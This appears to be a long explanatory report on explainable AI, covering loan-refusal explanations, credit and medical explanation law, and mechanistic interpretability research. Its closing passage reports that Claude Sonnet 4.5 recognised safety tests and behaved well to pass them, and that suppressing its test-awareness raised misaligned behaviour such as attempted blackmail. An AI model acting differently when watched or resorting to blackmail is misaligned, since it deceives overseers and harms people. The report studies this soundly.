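The 20-point penalty doubles income's share from −10 to −20 but does not change the income counterfactual. An income of £55,000 is still exactly enough for approval, because raising income to that level also removes the penalty. A longer credit history does not remove the penalty, so the applicant would now need six more years of history instead of four.

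### Comparing her with past applicants

An example-based explanation presents similar cases. The bank could tell the woman about an earlier applicant with an income of £36,000, a debt ratio of 27% and seven years of credit history, who scored 621 and got the loan. The two applicants differ mainly in their debt ratios, so she can see that this is probably why the other applicant succeeded and she didn't.

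This explanation does not tell her the rule, so she has to infer it. Had the bank chosen a successful applicant with £52,000, 38% and seven years, she would have blamed her income. If the first applicant owned a house, she might conclude that this was what mattered, even though the model ignores home ownership. Files with more facts give her more differences to choose from.

Finding similar cases raises the same problem of comparing pounds with years. Sudjianto and Burakov measured similarity using the model itself, which consisted of many small decision trees that each sort applicants into groups. They counted how often two applicants ended up in the same group. This finds people whom the model treats alike, but an applicant may not consider them similar to herself. The bank would also have to protect the other customers' privacy.

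### A simple stand-in for a complex model

If a model is too complex to describe, a program can build a simpler one that imitates it and explain that instead. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method of this type. LIME creates many variations of a case, runs the complex model on each and gives more weight to those closest to the original. It then fits a simple formula, usually with only a few inputs, to the results. The weights in the formula are a local explanation, which describes how the complex model behaves near the original case.

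Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model trained to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts with that word were about atheism. The model was using a quirk of the collection that would not help it elsewhere, and its accuracy score alone would not have revealed this.

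On the bank's original formula, LIME would mostly just recover the weights, which are 2 points per £1,000 of income, −3 per percentage point of debt ratio and 10 per year of credit history. The version with the penalty is a better test. If the variations stay within £4,000 and four percentage points of the applicant's real values, all of them incur the penalty, so the simple formula fits perfectly but doesn't reveal that the penalty exists. If the variations range more widely, some escape the penalty, and the simple formula gives income and debt ratio more weight. The explanation therefore depends on how far the program varies the applicant's values.

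Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple formula fits and telling the user. That would expose many bad imitations, but not the one that fits perfectly but misses the penalty. The variations are also partly random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) says users should not overlook the uncertainty this adds. Thomson, van Stein and colleagues note in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* that some variations may be impossible in reality. A program might, for instance, invent a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. Nair and colleagues doubt that LIME suits loan refusals at all, because a refused applicant can be far from anyone who passed, and a formula that works near her may not work near them.

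### Models simple enough to read

Anyone who has the bank's own formula can calculate the shares, rank the reasons and find the counterfactuals without a stand-in. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can understand in this way for important decisions. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks that explaining black boxes, instead of building understandable models, is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

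*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's stricter proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. If lawmakers adopted this rule, black boxes would probably be rare in such decisions.

The main objection is that readable models make more mistakes. Thomson and colleagues state this as a general rule for models ranging from simple formulas to deep neural networks. But an article in Communications of the ACM reports that readable models can be as accurate as black boxes on data in tables, while neural networks do remarkably well with images and language. Credit records are tables, so Rudin's argument is strongest for loans. It is much weaker for systems that read X-rays or answer questions in English, which may have no readable alternative of similar quality.

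Banks also object that publishing a readable model makes it easy to copy or game. Partial explanations keep the model only partly secret. The woman's three counterfactuals show that 13.3 percentage points of debt ratio, £20,000 of income and four years of credit history are worth the same to the bank. If she knew that the model added up points, she could work out exactly who would pass. Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to be reluctant to give many counterfactuals for this reason.

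A readable rule can still be a bad one. With the penalty in force, a person with a debt ratio of 36% loses 20 points if she earns £39,999 but not if she earns £40,000. This jump is easy to explain but hard to justify, although Nair and colleagues argue that nobody could rationalise such jumps and explain them to applicants. A readable model at least lets people see the jump and complain about it.

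### When methods disagree

The bank could truthfully name any of the three inputs as the most important. The applicant loses the most points on debt ratio when the bank compares her with the average, and on income when it compares her with the best possible values. Credit history has the largest weight in the formula, at 10 points per year, but that depends on the units, since income would have a weight of 20 if the bank measured it in tens of thousands of pounds.

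These calculations are all correct, but they answer different questions. They seem to conflict because the word "important" is used for all of them. Much disagreement between methods is probably of this kind. Some of it is real, because many methods only estimate their answers on complex models, and the estimates can be poor. The article in Communications of the ACM describes a study in which leading methods regularly gave different reasons for a model's output. Most practitioners had no way to resolve the differences, so they might choose the explanation closest to what they already believed.

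Testing can resolve some disputes. To check whether an income of £55,000 would have been enough, the bank can run the model once with that income. It can check a Shapley value by recalculating it from the mixed applicants' scores. But no test of the model can show whether the average applicant or the best possible one is the right baseline, because that depends on what the person wanted to know.

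### Accurate explanations that conceal unfairness

Someone who can choose among accurate explanations can use that choice to hide things. Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair system look fair, and it can be done without saying anything false.

Suppose the bank uses the original formula but secretly takes 40 points off anyone over 60. A man of 62 applies with an income of £40,000, a debt ratio of 30% and seven years of credit history. The bank scores him at 580 and refuses him, though at 59 he would have scored 620 and got the loan. It can truthfully tell him that he would have passed with an income of £60,000 or a debt ratio of 16.7%. He will probably conclude that he earns too little or owes too much.

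Developers often limit the search for counterfactuals to things a person can change, which is sensible if the aim is to give advice. Nobody can become younger, so the program never mentions age, even if no one at the bank intended to hide it. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about race, and find it especially worrying because the American law that requires lenders to give reasons is an anti-discrimination law.

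Feature attribution would reveal the discrimination if the bank compared the man with the average applicant, assuming that applicant is under 60. His age would receive −40 and his credit history +20. But if the bank compared him only with other people over 60, his age would receive zero. That comparison would remove the evidence of discrimination, even though comparing people with similar applicants sounds fair.

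How a program presents an input can have a similar effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a lending example in which grouping ages into bands for the explanation makes age look less important to a decision, though the model stays the same. It also shows the effect in the explanation for one person in a real income dataset. A lender could use bands to make age look less important, or because they are easier to read.

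Anyone who can run the model could expose the rule by changing only the man's age to 59. He can't run it, so what he learns depends on what the bank chooses to tell him. Barocas and colleagues see this as a new power that explanations give to lenders, although requiring explanations was meant to give some power back to applicants.

### When a partial explanation is honest

A partial explanation is honest if it is faithful and the person receiving it can tell which question it answers and what it omits. Omission alone cannot make an explanation dishonest, because every method here leaves something out.

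The bank could explain this to the woman in only a few sentences. It could tell her that she scored 580 and needed 620. It could also say that, compared with the average applicant, her debt ratio lowered her score by 30 points and her income lowered it by 10, while her credit history raised it by 20. It should add that the average applicant would also have been refused. If it gives her a counterfactual, it should say that the figure assumes nothing else changes and that other changes could also work.

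The bank has to name an omitted factor, not just give a vague warning, if knowing about it would change what a reasonable person did next, including whether they complained. If the bank told the 62-year-old man how much more he would need to earn, and added only that it had also considered other factors, he would know that something had been left out but would have no reason to suspect that his age decided the outcome.

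Some refusals have no main reason, as when an applicant narrowly misses the cutoff because of a hundred small deductions. Any list of four main reasons would then suggest a pattern that does not exist, and the bank should tell her that there was no main reason. It could still give her a short, accurate counterfactual, since a small improvement in almost anything might have been enough.

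## The case for sector-specific explanations, tested on credit and medicine

A bank can explain a refusal accurately in many ways, but it does not have to decide from scratch which explanation to give each applicant, because refused applicants tend to want to know similar things and the law specifies some of what the bank must tell them. The case for sector-specific explanations, in which designers settle the questions, vocabulary and audience in advance for one field of use, rests on this. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

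1. Within a sector, people ask a limited range of questions about AI decisions.
2. The sector already has a vocabulary for the answers, such as "debt ratio" or "tumour stage".
3. Designers know who will receive the explanations and roughly how much those people understand.
4. They also know what each audience will use an explanation for, such as contesting a refusal or choosing a treatment.
5. Designers can therefore decide once which causes to report and how to word them, and a narrow program can apply those decisions to each case.

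If this is right, a machine can give useful explanations within a sector without having general intelligence. People still need general intelligence to design the explanations, but they use it beforehand, as the designers of Google Maps did. The argument doesn't imply that the machine could answer every question an applicant or a patient might think of.

### What designers can settle in advance

The law gives the first two premises some support. Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that American law varies greatly in when it requires an explanation. A judge has to explain a criminal sentence, for example, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. The required content varies much less. An explanation typically has to show whether and how certain factors affected the outcome, and engineers can prepare for that if they know the factors.

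Much of the preparation consists of translating a system's inputs into terms people use. A hospital's software may take in tens of thousands of variables about a patient, while a doctor would speak of sepsis or hypertension. If designers know that people will ask about hypertension, they can train the system to recognise it from labelled examples and then test how much it affects the output. This is much harder if nobody foresaw the question, and in a lawsuit the parties often work out which factors matter only after the event. A company that has never recorded its customers' ages cannot find out whether its program uses shopping habits as a stand-in for age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want the law to let companies collect such sensitive data for testing.

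A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can usually offer some later if the patient sues, though they may not be the true ones. An AI system can explain a decision later only if its designers prepared for this in advance, for instance by having it store the data behind each decision.

Valérie Beaudouin and colleagues turn this into a design method in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*. Designers start with the context, which includes the audience, the harm the system could do, the relevant law and any practical need for explanations, such as obtaining a safety certificate. They then look at the available techniques and choose the explanations whose benefits most exceed their costs. Suppose a partly self-driving car fails to detect a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once so that she can take over. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of what the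 car's systems did, which would overwhelm the driver.

This example suggests that a sector is often too large a unit, because the driver and the engineer deal with the same car but need different explanations. The argument works best for a specific kind of decision, audience and purpose.

### How many kinds of question there are

The premise that people ask a limited range of questions is partly testable. For Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, the starting point was a bank of questions that existing techniques could answer. It had nine categories. Three cover the system's training data, its output and its performance, and another covers how it works overall. The remaining five concern a single case:

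- Why did the system give this result?
- Why didn't it give a different one?
- What would it do if the case were different in some way?
- What would have to change to get another result?
- What could change without affecting the result?

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 people at IBM, mostly designers of AI products, and collected 170 questions that users might ask. The question bank covered 124 of them, or 73%. Another 22 did not apply to AI products in general, such as a request for a summary of an article. Excluding those, the bank covered 84%. The remaining 24 fell into only five further types.

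This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write explanations in advance. But the questions came from designers speaking for their users. A question can also fit a category without being answerable, like the what-if question about the year an applicant spent caring for her father.

In the interviews, the choice of question also varied with a person's role, knowledge and available time, and with whether they had just started using the system or had just seen a surprising result. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users need to know the reason for a delay because they can do nothing about the weather but may be able to solve a smaller problem with a quick phone call. Liao and colleagues conclude that users' needs are hard to define in advance, and recommend investigating them for each application. This makes it less likely that a list of questions could replace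 designers' own judgment, though they may still need to make that judgment only once for each product.

A later paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), proposes a way to do this. Designers start with users' questions, use a guide to match them to techniques, and evaluate the result against the same questions. Liao and colleagues demonstrated the process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

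### Six types of explanation for one refusal

Some questions about a decision concern things other than the model. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) covers these too, and distinguishes six types of explanation, drawing partly on citizens' juries. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote it with The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The right-hand column applies the six types to the woman whose loan application the bank refused.

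| Type | What it covers | What the bank could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Her debt ratio lowered her score more than anything else, compared with the average applicant |
| Responsibility | Who develops and manages the system, and who can review a decision | How to ask a member of staff to review the refusal |
| Data | What data the decision used, and where it came from | Which credit agency supplied her payment history |
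| Fairness | What the organisation does to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably | How its refusal rates compare for similar applicants of different ages |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | How often its predictions of default are right |
| Impact | The effects on the person and on society | What the refusal could mean for her, and how the bank monitors such effects |

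Most of these types can cover both how an organisation designed and ran its system and what happened in one case. The organisation chooses which of the six to give according to the decision and the audience, which may be a customer, an auditor or a staff member who has to pass the explanation on.

Only the rationale explanation gives the bank's reason for refusing this applicant, though the data explanation may help her find a mistake. The others mostly help her judge whether to trust the system. They are closer to justification, which the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute state as the main aim. A bank could therefore publish a great deal about its fairness reviews and accuracy tests while telling her almost nothing about her debts. The responsibility explanation is still useful because it tells her whom to contact when the prepared answers do not fit her case.

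The six types are the same for a bank and a hospital, so they are not sector-specific. They are headings, and each organisation still has to write the content under them.

### Refusal notices in the United States

The case for sector-specific explanations ought to be stronger in credit than in almost any other field. Lenders make the same kind of decision millions of times, usually from facts that fit in a table, and American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before they used machine learning.

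The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, normally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she fell short of its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments add that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted, even if their relevance is unclear, so if the age of her car was a main reason, the lender has to name it.

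Credit notices closely fit the argument for sector-specific explanations. The law specifies the question a notice must answer, which is what the main reasons for the decision were. A sample form supplies much of the vocabulary, with entries such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A program can then rank the factors and print the highest, so producing the notice doesn't require general intelligence.

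If the notice lists late payments and the applicant knows she has always paid on time, she has reason to check her credit report for a mistake. She may also spot a reason that looks improper. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It could list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short or how long would have been enough. An applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying needs a counterfactual, which the law does not require. So a sector can settle on a question that is easy to answer and leave out another that its customers care about.

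The duty to give reasons is harder to meet with complex models. In a 2022 circular, the bureau said that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against simply ticking the nearest reason on the sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation, which the circulars interpret, so the bureau can issue or withdraw such guidance without changing the law.

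The shopping example shows that designers cannot do the general thinking just once. The sample form's vocabulary reflects what lenders used to consider. When lenders add new kinds of data, someone has to work out what to call them and how much detail an applicant needs.

### A general right applied to credit in Europe

European law instead provides a right to an explanation that covers automated decisions in every sector. The case about the refused €10-a-month phone contract shows how that right applies to credit, and how a prepared explanation can go wrong. The credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that implied very good credit standing. Yet the assessment used by the phone operator had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

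The Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that the company's information was false. It appointed an expert, who thought the customer should receive at least the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

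In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, however complex these are. The explanation must be simpler than the formula. It could state, for example, how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its two results differed.

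The Court derived this standard from the purpose of enabling people to contest automated decisions. European law gives them that right, and they cannot exercise it effectively without understanding the reasons for a decision. This supports the premise that an explanation's purpose helps determine what it should contain. The standard is general, but the suggested way of meeting it is specific to this kind of decision.

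The case also shows why somebody has to check prepared explanations. "We gave these facts equal weight" is easy to understand, and the customer had an obvious reason to doubt it only because her good score conflicted with the refusal. Had the company sent her a bad score, she might never have noticed that the explanation was false. A company that says the information includes trade secrets or other people's data now has to give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

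The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, but it can still apply to a credit agency when someone else makes the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the Court had already settled this in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. An agency's score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract.

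The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person uses an AI system's output. Article 86 lets people ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including assessing a person's creditworthiness.

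In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm summary Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the new date for systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services is 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in the ninth chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The right therefore appears to be in force already. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender might argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation until December 2027, and courts may have to settle the question.

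### One cancer tool and four audiences

Medicine is a harder test, because the same output goes to people who need very different things from it. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to explore the problems of regulating medical AI. On 18 March 2025 it held an online workshop on explanation with people from the health service, government, universities and industry. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, the participants agreed that different audiences need different explanations:

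- Developers need to find out how their system works and fix it when it goes wrong.
- Regulators need evidence that it is safe and effective, for which explanations of its overall behaviour are useful.
- Clinicians need to see why it made a particular recommendation and whether that fits accepted medical practice.
- Patients mostly don't want technical details. They want a readable account of how a decision about their health was made, so that they can give informed consent.

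The participants tried these ideas on OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One of its models extracts information about the patient, and the other matches the patient to possible treatments. The system combines language models with hand-written rules and draws on national guidelines, clinical trials and data about earlier treatments. Its developers provide charts, a display of the steps leading to each recommendation, and a written statement of how the system works. The workshop also considered a SHAP chart showing which words in a clinical report most affected the information the AI extracted.

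For this single, well-defined task, designers have prepared different explanations for different audiences. The SHAP chart can help a developer discover that the system misinterprets a certain phrase, and the list of steps can help a clinician spot a doubtful step. Participants wanted a standard template for the written statements. They also wanted screens that begin with a summary and let users open further details.

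They also warned that too much information can reduce people's confidence, while too little detail can lead to blind trust. This is the opinion of experienced people, not an experimental result, and lower confidence is sometimes desirable. If OncoFlow recommends the wrong drug, the explanation should make the doctor less confident. A better reason to keep explanations short is that clinicians have little time, and a long explanation may hide the one step they ought to question.

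The workshop also found that an account of the system's steps could not supply information missing from a patient's record. The record may leave out her home life and preferences, which specialists normally consider when they meet to discuss her treatment. If it doesn't say that she lives alone, far from the hospital, and would rather take tablets than travel for a weekly infusion, the system cannot use those facts. Participants therefore wanted the explanation to show what information was missing, so that the clinicians could supply it. Some suggested giving patients a diary that the specialists could consult.

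### What doctors want instead of the system's reasons

A display of steps is useful only to the extent that it matches what the system did. A rule that excludes a drug for patients with kidney disease is easy to report faithfully. A language model's account of how it interpreted a pathology report may be no more reliable than the other self-explanations that researchers have tested. But if OncoFlow gives the tumour's stage and shows where the report mentions it, the doctor can check the stage by reading that passage, without relying on the model's account.

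One designer whom Liao and colleagues interviewed had reached a similar conclusion while working on another clinical tool. Doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The designer's team instead copied how a doctor would defend a treatment, by finding a paper about similar patients and pointing to the statements for and against the treatment.

Strictly speaking, this is a justification rather than an explanation. It would be a poor substitute in credit, where an applicant may suspect that the true reasons were improper. A doctor who must choose a treatment and can judge the evidence may reasonably care more about whether the recommendation is right. The two sectors therefore differ even in whether they mainly need explanations, which is a good reason not to impose one standard on both.

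American law builds this idea into its definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that definition, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as a device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must support health professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

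The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers describe the software's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of its validation. In the revision, the FDA also relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

In the United States, then, explaining a medical program's decisions can qualify it for lighter regulation, but the developer does not owe the patient an explanation. A program that reads X-rays cannot qualify this way, however well it explains its decisions, and its developer normally has to meet the FDA's requirements for device makers. This seems sensible, because it is much easier to test whether such a program finds tumours than to explain how it recognises them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also treat evidence of overall performance as an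 alternative to explanation.

The European right in Article 86 also has a gap in medicine. Much medical AI is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, but Article 86 covers only the separate list of high-risk uses. Although that list includes the triage of emergency patients, a patient whose doctor uses an AI system to choose a cancer drug may well have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

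### Explanations that do not transfer

Cartwright, an Oxford University researcher writing for the OECD, points out that an AI system may work in a new field after retraining, but its explanation system may not. A mechanism designed for a board game may be unable to explain how a protein folds, however much it is modified. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman similarly writes that an approach that meets the goals of explanation in one domain will often fail to meet them in another.

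This is a serious objection to the hope that explanations for credit and medicine will combine into a general explainer, but it has little force against sector-specific explanations, whose defenders already assume that each field needs its own. Some parts do transfer; for example, developers can calculate Shapley values for both a lending model and OncoFlow's reading of clinical reports. For each one, they still have to decide what to compare a case with, which inputs to report together and what to call them.

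Another of Cartwright's examples poses a bigger problem for sector-specific explanations. Chemists use AI to plan how to make a complicated molecule from simpler ones. Suppose the plan alternates between reactions at low and high temperatures, which wastes energy. A chemist would want to know why. The answer might involve the price of a reagent, the toxicity of an intermediate product, an unwanted side reaction or the equipment available. If the plan includes unusual steps that chemists have rarely studied, it may be hard to judge whether the explanation is any good.

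This is one task in one field, with an expert audience and a precise vocabulary, yet the questions are still open-ended. Restricting explanations to one sector is therefore enough only if the decisions are fairly routine, as loan refusals are. Sector-specific explanations are likely to be weakest for systems valued for finding things nobody expected.

### The cost of doing it again for every sector

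If explanations do not transfer between sectors, each new set costs money. Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost, including design, record-keeping, lost accuracy and the exposure of trade secrets. Design is expensive because no single approach suits every application, and the same application may need different explanations in countries with different laws.

How much the design cost matters depends largely on the number of decisions. If a set of explanations costs £500,000 to design and a lender uses it for a million applications, the cost is 50p per application. If a hospital uses it for 500 patients with a rare disease, the cost is £1,000 per patient. The hospital may still think this worthwhile if a mistake could kill someone, but a developer might not bother. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that specialised companies could build explanation systems separately from the AI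 systems they explain, which would let several hospitals or small lenders share the expense.

Sometimes there are good reasons to tell people less. Beaudouin and colleagues cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of the world's GDP and that the authorities seize less than 1% of that money. Banks have said they don't use better detection systems partly because those systems are hard to explain. Telling customers exactly what makes a transfer look suspicious would also help criminals avoid detection. A sector-specific approach can give detailed explanations to investigators and regulators but not to the people under suspicion.

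More worryingly, explanations seem to benefit mainly the organisations that produce them. Newman describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation techniques. Most used them internally, above all to help engineers check their models, and many were unclear about what the explanations were supposed to achieve. So organisations can produce explanations when they have a use for them, but without a law like the one on refusal notices, they have less reason to produce them for customers.

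### Cases that nobody planned for

Any set of prepared answers will fail some people. The applicant who spent a year caring for her father will receive the standard reasons, perhaps low income and missed payments. These reasons are true, but she wanted to know whether the bank would make an exception for a temporary problem that is now over. OncoFlow has a similar difficulty with a patient whose circumstances are not in her record.

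The usual reply is that a person can review unusual cases. European law gives people the right to human intervention in many important automated decisions, and the responsibility explanation should tell them how to ask for it. But this helps the applicant only if the reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to change the decision, and can do more than repeat the same four reasons.

It also requires someone to notice that the case is unusual. The program will print its standard reasons for the carer as it does for anyone else, so she will usually have to complain. She can at least learn from a standard reason such as "missed payments" which part of her history to discuss. Designers can also help by stating what the system did not consider, as participants in the MHRA workshop wanted.

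This reply is a partial concession to the view that open-ended explanation needs general intelligence. Prepared explanations handle the common questions. The arrangement works without a generally intelligent machine partly because people, who have general intelligence, are still available to handle the rest.

### One model in many sectors

The argument assumes that designers know what a system is for. That was a safe assumption for a credit model, but a single language model can now assess a loan application, summarise a medical record and plan a chemical synthesis, so its developer cannot know the questions, vocabulary or audience in advance. The MHRA also notes recent work in which an advanced language model, when told to act as a doctor, gave recommendations similar to those of a regulated medical device, although it was not designed as one.

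The organisation that uses the model can still settle these things. An American bank must give a refused applicant specific reasons whatever software it uses, and Article 86 likewise gives people a right against the organisation that made the decision, not the model's developer. This gives the organisation a reason to limit what the model does. A bank could have a language model extract an applicant's income and debts from her documents, then apply a simple formula to those figures itself. The bank could use the formula to give exact reasons for its decision, and the applicant could check the extracted figures against her own papers. OncoFlow makes a similar check possible because it extracts information and matches treatments in separate steps.

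General-purpose models may also make sector-specific explanations easier to produce. A model could draft the wording for a new field, adapt it for a patient or a regulator, and suggest questions the designers had overlooked. The reasons would still have to come from tests of the system that made the decision.

None of this helps someone who takes her questions straight to a chatbot. She may ask about her loan, then a rash, then her employment contract, and want reasons for each piece of advice. No bank or hospital has narrowed the task or prepared the answers, and there may be no staff to take over when her case is unusual. Explaining the system's outputs in these conversations is the open-ended problem that dividing the work into sectors was meant to avoid.

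## Complete and task-specific accounts of a network's internals

Nobody prepares a chatbot's explanations subject by subject, and its own account of its reasons may be wrong. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead examine the internals of the network that produced the answer. They disagree about how complete an explanation should be. Some want a full account of how a network works, while others pick one question and use whatever internal evidence helps answer it.

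### Features, circuits and probes

A neural network consists largely of simple units called neurons. Each combines the numbers it receives, using the network's weights, and passes on a result called its activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity because they encode what the model is processing but are hard for people to read.

Reverse-engineering a network means working out what procedure it follows from its weights and activations. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah describes this work in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear in a photograph. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. For example, a circuit for recognising cars might combine features for wheels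 and windows.

A probe is a less ambitious tool, a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. A researcher could build one for harmful requests by recording the activations on several hundred harmful and harmless requests and fitting a simple formula that separates the two groups. The probe could then flag new harmful requests, but it would not show what the model does with that information.

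### What a complete account looks like

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows that even tiny networks are hard to explain completely. ARC studied networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and tried to work out each network's accuracy from its weights, without measuring it on examples.

The smallest network has ten weights and takes two numbers as input. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, which has two neurons and is easy to follow. One neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't, and the other does the same with the numbers swapped. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The network gives the first position a score of 2 − 0 = 2 and the second a score of 0 − 2 = −2, so its output is the first position, where the 3 is.

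The trained network does almost the same thing, but for some inputs it weights the two numbers unequally, by about one part in 2,000. This causes mistakes when the numbers are nearly equal. From this mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The account covers practically all of the network's behaviour, including how often it makes mistakes.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | ARC's account in January 2026 |
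|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Covers 5 of 16 neurons |

In the largest of these networks, ARC found that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and that four others make related comparisons. This inspired a handmade network with 99% accuracy, but ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to anything in the handmade one. ARC also could not use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. Running the network on 1,000 random lists would typically give an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to get an equally good estimate from the weights with the same amount of computation.

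ARC's definition of full understanding is stricter still. It measures, in bits, everything an explanation leaves to coincidence, and requires the total to be no larger than the amount of selection that went into training the network. The account of the ten-weight network leaves about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly low enough. This standard rules out explaining a larger network by checking every case separately, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation.

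### Networks designed to be easier to read

Researchers can also train networks that are simpler inside. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron had few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller on average than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

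The researchers checked the circuits in two ways. When they replaced all activity outside a circuit with average values, the model could still do the task, and when they disabled only the circuit, its performance collapsed. A circuit that passes both tests is a faithful account of how the model does that task, within the accuracy the researchers required, but they can learn little from it about the model's other abilities.

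Explanations of specific behaviours have clearly improved. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour of a language model included over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels in all. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, often after a day's work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in sparse models can each be explained separately, far more than in ordinary models.

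However, these are new models built for the purpose. They do not explain the chatbots people already use, although Gao expects that researchers could extend the methods to existing models.

### The pragmatic programme

Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

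The team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders was one reason. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The team spent much of 2024 on this method. The new description always lost some of the original, and larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed. The team could measure the loss but did not know how small it had to be for the method to be useful.

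Any attempt at a complete account faces other obstacles. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the disabled part look unimportant. Leading models also reason at length and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single pass through the network.

The team's main example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic's existing safety tests found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, but the model had become good at detecting tests and selected the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

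This partly explains the perfect score and resembles a counterfactual, indicating that the model would have behaved worse if it had been less aware of the test. It is not conclusive, because the pattern might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt this. The result also depended on the choice of pattern, since several others stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests looked for.

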